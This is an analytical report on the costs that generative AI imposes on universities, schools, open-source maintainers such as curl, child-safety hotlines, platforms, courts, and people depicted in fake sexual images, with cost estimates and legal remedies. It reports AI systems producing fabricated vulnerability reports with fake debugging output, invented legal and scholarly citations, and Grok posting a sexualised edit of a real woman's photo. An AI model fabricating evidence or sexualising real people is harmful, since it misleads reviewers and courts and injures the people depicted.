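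A low error rate can still produce many false accusations. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100, and a detector catches 80 of those. If it also flags 1% of the 900 essays that students wrote themselves, 9 of the 89 flagged essays are false positives. If it flags 5%, 45 of 125 are, which is more than a third. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023 after calculating that a 1% error rate could mean 750 wrongly flagged papers out of 75,000 a year.

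Cases at the Australian Catholic University show how such accusations can harm students. ABC News reported in October 2025 that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. The university called the numbers substantially overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. The university took six months to clear one nursing student. While she was applying for graduate jobs, her transcript listed her results as withheld. The university abandoned Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

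The Edinburgh Napier estimate counts only staff, so it would leave out the student's lost time and job prospects. The university's choice of evidence, as well as AI, caused these losses, so a developer could reasonably object to paying for all of them. Many universities now put less weight on detection, at least on paper. HEPI's *What UK university AI policies actually do* (2026) counted keywords in 96 policies and classified 83 as mainly about education and four as mainly about detection.

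### Fake images of pupils and staff

Fake images burden schools in a different way. A coursework case takes a few hours, while a fake sexual image of a pupil can involve her parents, the police, a counsellor and the pupil who made it, all within days. AI's role is also clearer. Faking pictures once took some technical skill, but people can now use an app, Sergio Alexander of Texas Christian University told the Associated Press in a report carried by PBS.

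Surveys measure how many people have heard of such incidents, not how many occurred. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) polled 1,316 American students and 1,006 teachers. Some 40% of the students and 29% of the teachers knew of a deepfake, sexual or not, depicting someone associated with their school in 2023–24. 404 Media reported that among teachers who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school, 58% said it showed a student and 43% said it showed a member of staff.

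Schools Week's *Quarter of teachers report pupils use AI to generate sexual images* covers a poll of teachers in England by the polling service Teacher Tapp. In the poll, 23% of secondary teachers knew of a pupil at their school who had made a sexual image or video of another pupil, and 12% said pupils had targeted a member of staff. Among primary teachers, the figures were 3% and 2%. These figures don't show what share of schools had an incident, because one widely discussed case could account for dozens of answers.

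Since September 2026, government guidance has required English schools to handle AI-made sexual images of children as safeguarding incidents, as they do real photographs, which gives schools less freedom to treat them as a minor disciplinary matter. American schools seem less ready. Banerji (2026) reports in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* that an Education Week survey from November 2026 found many educators poorly informed about the risk. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Education Week that school policies should also prepare staff to support the pupils depicted.

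Preparation could easily take more staff time than the incidents. If a fifth of England's roughly 3,500 state secondary schools had one case a year, and each case took 40 staff hours, the total would be 28,000 hours a year. A single two-hour training session for all of the roughly 215,000 teachers in those schools would take 430,000 hours. Schools can't safely skip the training, because they don't know which of them will have a case.

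A few incidents cost far more than these averages. At Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania, two boys made 347 fake images and videos of about 60 girls. Parents threatened to sue, and the head of school and the board president both left in November 2024.

### Time saved in preparation and marking

Teachers also use AI, and the time it saves them should be counted against its costs. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools, carried out for England's Education Endowment Foundation. Teachers who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 56 minutes a week preparing lessons for the classes in the trial, compared with 81 minutes for those who did not use AI. A panel that did not know how each lesson had been prepared found no difference in quality. Saving 25 minutes a week adds up to about 16 hours over a 38-week school year, as much staff time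 as six of Edinburgh Napier's misconduct cases.

Self-reported savings are larger. In a 2025 Gallup survey of 2,232 American public school teachers, those who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. People often misjudge how much time they save, and the teachers who gain most are the most likely to keep using AI. Four in ten American teachers say they have had no AI training, according to Rubin in *Survey*.

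University teachers report a less favourable balance. In the 2025 Time for Class survey, reported in D2L's *Instructor Workload*, 38% of instructors said AI had increased their workload and 11% said it had reduced it. Those with more work mainly blamed concerns about cheating (71%), redesigning assessments (61%) and learning to use the tools (47%). Among instructors who used AI daily, 36% reported less work. In the 2026 survey, daily users were nearly four times as likely as monthly users to report a reduction. D2L concludes that universities should get their staff to use AI every day, but daily users may be people whose work already suited AI.

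Another survey, EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Learning Assessment* (2026), is based on 438 responses from people who set and mark assessments. EDUCAUSE, an association whose members work in university technology, collected the responses between 2 and 14 March 2026. It sums up respondents' views on whether AI makes teaching harder or easier as "It depends." About 92% agreed that AI can support the purpose of higher education "when used correctly", but the lead researcher, Jenay Robert, cautions that people who answer EDUCAUSE surveys probably like technology more than most. The survey measures attitudes, so it can't be used to calculate a net cost.

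### Paid hours, unpaid overtime and lost learning

A reader named Jonathan Jackson objected to the Edinburgh Napier estimate, arguing that misconduct cases cost universities no money unless they hire more people or pay staff extra. He accepted that the burden on people was real. His point matters for deciding whom to compensate.

Who bears the cost of a case that takes 2.7 hours of staff time depends on how the university finds those hours. If it pays hourly staff, it spends about £95. If salaried staff stay late, they lose an evening and the university's budget doesn't change. If they cancel meetings with students instead, the students lose teaching. An economist would count all three as costs, but a grant to the university would make up for only the first. It would help the staff who worked late only if the university used it to pay them or reduce their other duties.

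Lost learning could be the largest cost, and it needs the most careful evidence. In the Elon survey, 48% of faculty said generative AI had made their students' research worse and 20% said it had made it better. Such answers can't separate the effect of AI from that of the pandemic, phones or longer hours of paid work. Times Higher Education reports that a record 68% of British students now have a job in term time.

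Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower when they later took an exam without it. Pupils with the hint-giving version did much better in practice than those without AI and about the same in the exam.

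In a randomised study of 194 physics students at Harvard University, Greg Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more than twice as much with a carefully designed AI tutor as in a class with active teaching, and in less time. Both studies provide causal evidence, but they covered only a few lessons in mathematics and physics and used models that are now old. Neither measures what a student loses by having a chatbot write essays for three years. They show that the effect depends heavily on the tool's design, which developers partly control.

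### Records that would settle the bill

Universities could answer most of the open questions with information they already handle. The University of East Anglia's *FOI_25-147 Academic misconduct and artificial intelligence* (2025) responds to a request from a member of the public for yearly counts since 2019/20 of all confirmed misconduct, of plagiarism and of AI misuse. Those three series would show whether AI cases add to the total or replace older kinds of cheating. The counts would need to include dismissed cases, which also take up staff time and do the most harm to honest students.

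To turn case counts into costs, staff would have to record how many minutes they spent on each of a sample of cases, whether anyone received extra pay, and what work they put off. Departments would need similar records for redesigned assessments, along with when each course was last revised and when it was next due for revision. Invoices and payroll records would show spending on detectors and invigilators. Schools would have to log each fake-image incident once, with the hours each member of staff spent on it, so that nobody has to infer the number of incidents from what teachers have heard.

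A university could estimate how much AI increased misconduct cases by comparing courses that relied on take-home work with courses that already used supervised exams. Suppose that between 2019 and 2025, cases rose from 10 to 18 per 1,000 students in the take-home courses and from 10 to 13 in the exam courses. The rise of 3 in the exam courses would reflect changes that affected both groups, such as stricter reporting. The remaining 5 of the 8 added cases in the take-home courses would be a reasonable estimate of AI's contribution, provided that the two groups had followed similar trends before ChatGPT and that students had not chosen their courses according to how easy it was to cheat.

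## What it costs hotlines, platforms and volunteer-run projects

Hotlines take reports from strangers, and so do open-source projects, which publish their software's code for anyone to use. Unlike a university with its students, they don't know who will send them work or decide how much they get. People used to have to spend hours finding a software flaw before reporting it, which kept the number of reports down. Generative AI lets the sender skip most of that work, but the recipient still has to check whether the report is true.

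Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer tool curl, quotes an example from Contrast Security in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). An AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Checking them at half an hour each would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time, or about $36 per finding. Contrast Security sells security software, and its example concerns raw output, which a considerate person would sift before sending to anyone, although sifting saves the sender nothing.

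Rewards make this worse. From 2019, curl paid people who reported real security flaws a bounty averaging about $1,150 per flaw. If a report takes $150 worth of the sender's time, it is worth sending only if it has at least a 13% chance of earning the bounty. If AI cuts the sender's cost to $1, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. Curl's maintainers still have to do as much work to check each report.

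### False reports at curl

Phones, cars and game consoles contain curl, and Stenberg estimates that 30 billion copies are in use. He works on it full time, helped by a small team. In September 2025, seven experienced maintainers were handling three or four security reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Checking a report took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one maintainer.

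In a series of blog posts leading up to *The pressure*, Stenberg describes how AI changed that work. The share of reports that identified a real vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025. The team now had to read more than 20 reports for each real vulnerability, up from about 7.

The false reports were also becoming more convincing, which made them harder to dismiss than the badly written ones had been. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 that included a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugging tool. The function identified as the problem did not exist in curl, and the debugging output was fake. Stenberg admits that he wasted far too much time on it.

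He tried several remedies. He asked people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, and three or four said they had before everyone stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying out more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities.

Money can't have been the whole explanation. Other open-source bounty programmes, including those for Ruby and Node, had seen little or no increase in reports over the previous year. When Stenberg spoke about the problem at a conference, an audience member described a 600% rise at a project that had never offered a bounty.

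### Accurate reports in larger numbers

In March 2026 the false reports almost stopped, but the total kept growing. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% to 16%. By late May reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate. The table sets the number of reports in 2024 at 100 and uses Stenberg's approximate figures for the later periods.

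| Period | Reports | Real vulnerabilities | Reports per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15 | 7 |
| 2025 | 225 | 11 at most | 20 or more |
| Spring 2026 | 450 | 70 | 6 |

The remaining reports probably became accurate because language models improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Ending the bounty may have put off some opportunists, but it doesn't explain the greater accuracy.

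Curl's number of reports per vulnerability had recovered completely, but its maintainers were under more strain than ever. They had to deal with every report, and a real flaw takes longer to handle than a false one because someone has to write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code and draft a public warning. Stenberg was working more than his usual 50 hours a week, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about how much he worked.

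About 10 reports arrived each day during part of October 2026, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 24 October. If each took four hours, every member of a seven-person team would have to spend 40 hours a week on reports alone.

Whether this work is worth doing depends on the report. About 43% of the reports that curl received earlier in 2026 described bugs that posed no danger to security. Fixing bugs improves the program at no charge to users. But Stenberg complains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that AI models generate combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, and that treating the results as vulnerabilities protects no one.

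Some reports uncover serious flaws. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced that curl would bring forward its October release to fix a flaw it rated as high severity, the first at that level since 2023. AI probably helped find it, since Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) says that people had used AI for all of the hundreds of reports received in the preceding months. A maintainer who ignored AI-assisted reports would have left that flaw in billions of devices.

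Curl's maintainers also have little freedom to turn away reports of minor vulnerabilities. If they refuse to register a real vulnerability in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and have someone else register it. Some of the maintainers also sell support contracts that oblige them to keep curl secure.

Curl's own programmers wrote these flaws, so an AI company could fairly point out that they are responsible for repairing them. But AI has made these repairs urgent. Many of the flaws had sat unnoticed for years, when repairs could wait, and the same tools that find them for a helpful researcher will find them for a criminal. Users may well get safer software as a result, so a tax meant to reduce the number of accurate reports would be a mistake. There is a stronger case for paying the people who process those reports.

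### What AI companies have offered

In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. That would pay about 60 engineers for a year at $200,000 each. Alpha-Omega, one of the two organisations managing the money, had distributed over $7 million the year before, half of it to pay for security engineers at large open-source foundations. It hopes to help hundreds of thousands of projects. Split equally among just 100,000 projects, the new money would give each $125.

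Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux operating system, said in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem. But he thought the Open Source Security Foundation, the other organisation managing the money, had the resources to support projects that would help overworked maintainers sort and process the reports.

The companies have also offered projects work done by their models, but how much this helps depends on who checks the results. Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in important software by October 2026, but its staff had been able to review only about 6,000. It then launched OSS Scanner, a free scanning service for projects that ask to join. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the service sends its findings without human review. Projects get the findings sooner, but their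 maintainers now have to do the checking that held up Anthropic's staff.

Curl signed up, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team judged 5 to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs, so 41 reports identified something to fix. Three others were not bugs, and the change recommended in the last report would have created the flaw it was meant to prevent. Anthropic's service had rated all but one of its findings as low severity, but Stenberg thinks it still labelled far too many of them vulnerabilities. Two weeks later, 11 were still waiting for a fix. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

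GitHub and Microsoft did more of the checking themselves in a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 verified reports for six projects. Earlier in the year, a security engineer working with OpenAI spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues, one of which the curl team treated as a vulnerability (Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 12 June 2026). A company that runs the scan can check each finding once and decide how many scans to run, so it can usually do the first round of checking with less effort than the maintainers. However, only the maintainers may know whether anyone uses a feature in the way the AI finding describes.

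Companies that merely use curl have offered less. The curl project refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its team could rest, but promised to keep helping customers with support contracts. Stenberg thought the pause might persuade worried companies to buy a contract, but none did.

### NCMEC's 1.5 million reports

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which American companies must report child sexual abuse imagery they find on their services. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Many people read the last figure as a sign of a vast increase in AI-made abuse imagery.

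Most of those reports had nothing to do with AI-made pictures. Amazon had scanned billions of files from the public web before using them to train its models, and reported 1,098,047 possible matches with known abuse imagery. It had set its matching software to flag too much rather than too little, and human reviewers later found that 99.6% of the matches were false positives. Amazon withdrew 1,093,671 reports, leaving 4,376 of confirmed abuse imagery that somebody else had put on the web.

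The form that companies use to report to NCMEC had a single box marked "Generative AI", which they ticked for anything from an AI-made picture to a file in training data. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, describes the misunderstanding that resulted. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article. Amazon's explanation became public only in January 2026, through Bloomberg.

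NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon had chosen to include almost no detail in its reports, not even the files in question, and that NCMEC was working on a clearer form. Both were partly responsible for the confusion, but Amazon knew what its reports were about and could have explained in a sentence.

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now breaks the 2025 total down. The figures are rounded and don't add up exactly.

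| What the report was about | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| A user put an abuse file into an AI tool, with no written instruction in the report | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, with too little information to say what | 133,000 |
| A user uploaded a file and wrote instructions to try to generate abuse imagery | 30,000 |
| Abuse imagery that companies identified in training data | 12,000 |
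| A user generated or possessed AI-made abuse imagery | 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 182,000 for offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI abuse imagery. That matches the sum of three rows in the table, and four fifths of it comes from the row for files without written instructions. The users in that row had abuse imagery and gave it to an AI tool, but the reports don't establish how often the tool produced a new image.

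Excluding Amazon's scans, reports still rose from at most 67,000 in 2024 to about 400,000 in 2025. Some of the rise may come from companies looking harder. The counts can also be too low, because companies often fail to notice that a picture is synthetic. Between 2023 and 2025, they labelled about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's own staff labelled 158,000.

The number of reports therefore depends as much on how companies report as on what offenders do, so it would be a dangerous basis for a levy. At $100 a report, Amazon would have owed about $110 million for scanning its training data, while a competitor that never scanned its own would have owed nothing. A charge on verified cases would have cost Amazon about $440,000, but Amazon would still have been paying for pictures it had found and removed.

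The number of reports is also a poor measure of the hotline's workload. Analysts can't examine a picture that Amazon didn't send. They spend much of their time on new files, because NCMEC's software recognises files that someone has already labelled. In 2025 companies sent 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were unique. Analysts must review an image at least three times before NCMEC adds its digital fingerprint to the list it shares with companies. A newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file, so each one needs these reviews, whereas thousands of copies of an old picture may need none.

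### Platforms that host and platforms that generate

Commercial platforms can afford moderators, but their published costs contain little information about AI. TikTok told the US Senate that it expected to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety in 2024. It removed over 600 million videos that year, so the budget came to about $3 per removal, though it also covered much else. Match Group, which owns Tinder, says it spends more than $125 million a year. The games platform Roblox reported roughly $900 million for "infrastructure and trust & safety" in 2024, without separating server costs from safety costs.

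None of these totals separates AI-made material from the rest. Platforms also spent heavily before generative AI was common. Meta expected to spend more than $5 billion on safety and security in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. A platform that wanted AI companies to contribute would have to show how much its costs had risen since then and how much of the increase AI caused.

The music service Deezer has better evidence of volume. It detected about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and 60,000 a day a year later, when they made up 39% of everything it received. The tracks drew little attention from listeners, but fraudsters used programs to play them repeatedly and collect royalties. Deezer classed as many as 85% of their plays in 2025 as fraudulent. It built software to find the tracks and stopped recommending them. Other companies' generators produce this music,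 so those companies and their customers impose part of this cost on Deezer.

X, by contrast, moderates images made by its own corporate group's chatbot, Grok. Users can ask Grok to alter a photograph and post the result on X. When Grok produces a sexual picture of a real woman, the wages of the moderators who remove it are part of the cost of offering Grok, and nobody outside the group should reimburse them. The same is true when Meta or YouTube moderates videos made with its own generator.

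Many large companies now both run platforms and build generative AI tools, so a fund that reimbursed platforms would partly repay the companies that caused the expense unless it limited claims to material made with other companies' tools. A small forum with no generator of its own has a stronger claim, particularly in the United States, where it has to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Even so, platforms choose to accept uploads from anyone and earn money from the traffic, so they should bear some of the cost of screening those uploads.

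### Invented references in science and law

Journals and preprint servers (which post research papers before peer review) rely heavily on unpaid reviewers and moderators. In a 2025 study of more than two million preprints, Keigo Kusumegi, Yian Yin and colleagues estimated that researchers produced between a third and 60% more papers after they began using language models, depending on the field. Complex, polished writing had once been a sign of better research, but among AI-assisted papers it was associated with weaker research. Editors who used good prose as a quick guide to quality can no longer rely on it, much as Stenberg's team can no longer rely on clumsy writing to identify bad reports.

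More papers could mean more science. Researchers who write English as a second language gain the most from help with prose, and everyone benefits when sound experiments are written up faster. References to papers that don't exist are harder to defend. GPTZero, which sells AI detectors, checked 4,841 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and reported about 100 invented references in some 50 of them. Those 50 are only about 1% of the papers, but all had passed expert review. An invented reference suggests that no author read the bibliography, though it doesn't prove that the results are wrong.

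Courts have the same problem, and there it is easier to count. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings, mostly citations of cases that never happened. It had passed 1,000 entries by spring 2026 and was growing by several a day. The database includes only cases in which a judge discussed the problem, so it misses inventions that nobody caught. Its entries come from around the world, and they are few compared with the many millions of cases that courts hear each year.

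AI can generate a false citation in seconds, but the opposing lawyer and the judge's staff may each spend an hour searching for the case. Courts, unlike hotlines or volunteer projects, can order the person responsible to pay the cost. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge overseeing part of the California case nearly relied on a brief with false citations. He ordered the two law firms that filed it to pay about $31,100.

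The same year, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California's Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. The opposing side received no money, partly because it had not noticed the fabrications either. The lawyer who files a brief can prevent these errors far more easily than anyone else, since looking up a case takes a few minutes and every lawyer already has a duty to do it. Penalties work less well on people who represent themselves. These litigants account for a large share of the database, often can't pay, and may have turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford a lawyer.

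### Fees, limits and other defences

Organisations that can't charge senders afterwards have to restrict submissions. Every restriction also keeps out some people whose submissions would have been welcome.

| Defence | Example | Whom it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Fee or deposit | Suggested to curl, which declined | People with little money, or no easy way to pay abroad |
| Identity or endorsement | The preprint server arXiv's rules for new authors | Researchers without contacts in their field |
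| Limit per person | Two open code changes per contributor at curl | The most productive contributors |
| Automated screening | Curl's tests of proposed code | People whose good work the software misjudges |
| Temporary closure | Curl in July 2026 | Everyone |

A fee directly changes the sender's incentives. A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed charging $10 for each bug report and paying $20 if the bug proved real. A sender would break even if half their reports were good. At curl's 2025 success rate of under 5%, they would lose more than $9 a report on average. But if only security vulnerabilities counted, senders with the 2026 success rate of about 15% would still lose about $7 a report, and many useful reports would never arrive. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work and fees would deter some people with real findings.

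Identity checks work only if identities are hard to replace. Curl's bans failed because banned users could open new accounts for free. ArXiv used to let many newcomers post papers if they had a university email address. Since January 2026 it has generally required first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author. A student at a well-connected laboratory can get one quickly, but someone working alone in a country with few published researchers may not know whom to ask. ArXiv's computer science section had already stopped taking review articles, which summarise other people's research, unless a journal or conference had accepted them first. That rule moves the checking to peer reviewers, who are also short of time.

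Limits on submissions take little effort to run and don't require anyone to guess who used AI. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, now accepts at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher, after one person submitted more than 40 in a single round. This cap will affect few honest applicants. Curl's limit of two open code changes is tighter and applies even to people who write every line themselves. Limits also need some identity check, or a determined sender will use several names.

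Curl has also tried to spread the work. Since 26 October 2026 it has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users can install the fix, which adds risk for people who had no part in the dispute.

Automated screening can save the most labour where software can test the submission itself. Proposed changes to curl's code must pass about 200 automatic checks before a maintainer needs to look at them. A court could similarly check whether a cited case exists. Detecting whether AI wrote the text is less useful, since nearly every report curl now receives involves AI and many are correct.

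A project can also demand a working demonstration of each flaw. That would have stopped many of the reports of 2025, but the models of 2026 can write a demonstration after a prompt or two. Even when a demonstration proves that a bug exists, a maintainer still has to decide whether the bug could hurt anyone.

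## What people depicted in synthetic sexual images can recover

A person shown in a fake sexual picture can't stop new ones the way the curl project could close to new reports for a month, because anyone with a photograph of her can have another made. In most places, the law gives her a better chance of getting a picture taken down than of getting compensation for the harm.

### Lost work, schooling and safety

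One of the most detailed accounts of a single person's losses is still an allegation in a lawsuit. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that a woman in South Carolina posted a photograph of herself fully clothed on X on 2 January 2026, and woke the next day to find that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. X at first refused to remove it. She reported it several times a day, and it came down on the third day, after more than 100 people had seen it.

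She missed about five hours of work without pay while trying to get the picture removed, warning people that it was fake and dealing with the stress. At $20 an hour, she would have lost $100. A claim for lost wages would therefore leave out almost everything she complains of, including her panic about who had seen the picture, her worry that her employer would think it was real, and her fear that someone would ask Grok for a more explicit one.

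Survivors describe fear, lost work and months spent trying to get images removed in YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), an openly partisan account. Pupils can also lose schooling. The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that a Louisiana school sent a 13-year-old girl to an alternative school for more than ten weeks after she hit a boy she accused of showing around a fake nude picture of her.

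There is little evidence on how often synthetic sexual images cause serious harm. An American campaign group surveyed 361 people whose real intimate pictures had been shared. About 82% said that their work or social life had suffered, and 42% had sought psychological help. Respondents chose to answer the survey on a site for victims, so they had probably fared worse than average. The survey also concerned real pictures, though a fake can do similar damage when viewers believe it and can humiliate the person depicted even when they don't.

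### How common it is

Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries in 2023, and 2.2% said someone had made, shared or threatened to share a fake sexual picture of them. In an earlier survey of about 6,100 people in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, the figure was 14%, but that included any digitally altered sexual image. In a 2024 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by the child-safety group Thorn, about one in 17 of the teenagers said they had been a target. UNICEF and its partners estimated in 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been targeted within a year.

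Rates this low are sensitive to mistakes. If one respondent in 100 ticked the wrong box, nearly half of the apparent victims in the ten-country survey would have been wrongly counted. The survey also misses victims who have never found the pictures of themselves.

Campaigners use larger numbers. Open Magazine's *'Over 50 Million Impacted'* repeats the figure that Paris Hilton, who campaigns for a federal law on deepfakes, gave to members of Congress. If it described the United States alone, about 15% of Americans would be victims, roughly seven times the rate in the ten-country survey. Because the method behind the figure is unknown, nobody should use it to set the size of a fund or a levy.

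### Four possible defendants

Suppose Anna, a student in California, finds a fake nude picture of herself on a discussion forum. A man she knows slightly made it with a paid app, which the app's owner had built on another company's image model.

| Defendant | Legal basis | Main obstacle | What Anna could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | California's law on fake sexual material | Identifying him, and his lack of money | $1,500 to $50,000, or up to $250,000 if he acted with malice |
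| The app's owner | The same law, for knowingly helping him | The owner may be anonymous or abroad | The same sums, and an order to stop |
| The model's developer | Product liability or negligence | Distance from the picture, and no physical injury | Whatever a jury thinks her loss is worth |
| The forum | The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act | Section 230 blocks most claims over users' posts | Removal within 48 hours, but no money |

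Anna's best legal claim is against the man, but she has to prove who he is. If he posted anonymously, her lawyer can sue an unnamed defendant, demand the forum's records and then ask an internet provider to identify whose connection he used. Courts usually want some evidence for her claim before they order disclosure, and the provider may already have deleted its records.

App owners are often harder to reach. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind ClothOff, an app that turns photographs of people into fake nude images. Her lawyers, from a Yale Law School clinic, struggled to deliver the court papers because the company was registered in the British Virgin Islands and its operators seemed to be in Belarus. San Francisco's city attorney had more success with a suit against 16 websites that offered similar tools. Several went offline, and one company agreed to pay $100,000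 in penalties, which went to the government.

The developer may have plenty of money, but it can say it didn't make the picture or know the app existed. Grok's app, developer and host all belonged to one corporate group, so the woman in South Carolina has fewer companies to look for than Anna does.

### Federal law in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of someone, real or fake, without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the picture shows an adult and three if it shows a child. Making a picture of an adult and keeping it private doesn't violate the Act. A court that convicts someone must order restitution, but a victim can't start a prosecution herself.

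The act also requires platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing this duty in May 2026 and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, which go to the Treasury. If a forum ignores Anna's request, she can complain to the FTC, but the act doesn't let her sue for damages.

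The act is also limited by its definition of an intimate picture, which requires nudity, sexual conduct or bodily fluids. The bikini picture of the woman in South Carolina would probably not meet that definition, so X might have had no duty under the act to remove it even if the 48-hour rule had already been in force.

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue. Bloomberg Law's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026. According to Legisletter's *S. 1837* (2026), a victim could choose fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the picture was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. She would have ten years to sue from the day she discovered the picture or turned 18, whichever was later. A court could let her use a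 pseudonym and order the picture's deletion.

The bill covers people who knowingly make a fake, share it, hold it in order to share it, or request and receive it. They must have known that the person depicted had not consented, or recklessly ignored that possibility. This describes the man who made Anna's picture, but a developer would argue that none of its staff knew anything about her.

The House has not voted on the bill. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* notes that Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote. Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns supporters that they will have to start again if the House doesn't act before this Congress ends.

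The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a property right in realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) lists damages from $5,000 per work for individuals to $750,000 per work for online services that don't comply. The bill covers fake songs as well as fake nudes, and because it is not limited to nudity, it might also help someone shown in a bikini. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2026, and it is not yet law.

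### What a claim is worth

Before suing, Anna needs an estimate of what she would be left with. Let *p* be the chance of identifying the wrongdoer, *w* the chance of winning once she has, *A* the award, *S* the assets a court could seize and *C* her legal costs. Her expected recovery is

*p* × *w* × (the smaller of *A* and *S*) − *C*.

The table uses invented figures and assumes that the DEFIANCE Act, or a state law like it, applies to the man and the app.

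| Defendant | *p* | *w* | Award | Assets | Costs | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with $5,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | $150,000 | $5,000 | $12,000 | −$9,600 |
| The same man, larger award | 0.6 | 0.8 | $250,000 | $5,000 | $12,000 | −$9,600 |
| Man with $200,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | $150,000 | $200,000 | $12,000 | +$60,000 |
| App owner abroad | 0.1 | 0.7 | $150,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 | −$23,600 |
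| Developer, sued by Anna alone | 1 | 0.2 | $100,000 | Ample | $300,000 | −$280,000 |
| Developer, sued by 5,000 people together | 1 | 0.2 | $20,000 each | Ample | $1,000 each | +$3,000 |

The man with $5,000 is judgment-proof, meaning that he can't pay the damages a court could award. Adding $100,000 to the award wouldn't help Anna, because she could never collect it. With these odds and costs, suing him would make financial sense only if he had at least $25,000. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings would do the same calculation and turn the case down. A court might also order the man to pay her legal fees, but the money would have to come out of the same $5,000.

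In 2023 a Texas jury awarded a woman $1.2 billion against a former boyfriend who had posted real intimate pictures of her. Her lawyer said that she was unlikely to collect the money but that the verdict restored her good name. People may reasonably sue to restore their reputation, or to get a court order to delete the pictures, even when they expect to lose money.

The calculation may also underestimate what young defendants can pay, since they could earn more later. A debt for deliberate and malicious injury survives bankruptcy in the United States, and federal law lets creditors take up to a quarter of most people's take-home pay. A creditor could take at most $7,500 a year from a man who takes home $30,000, so collecting $150,000 would take 20 years even without interest. Texas doesn't let creditors take wages for debts of this kind. If a schoolboy made the image, many states limit what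 his parents have to pay.

### Grok in January 2026

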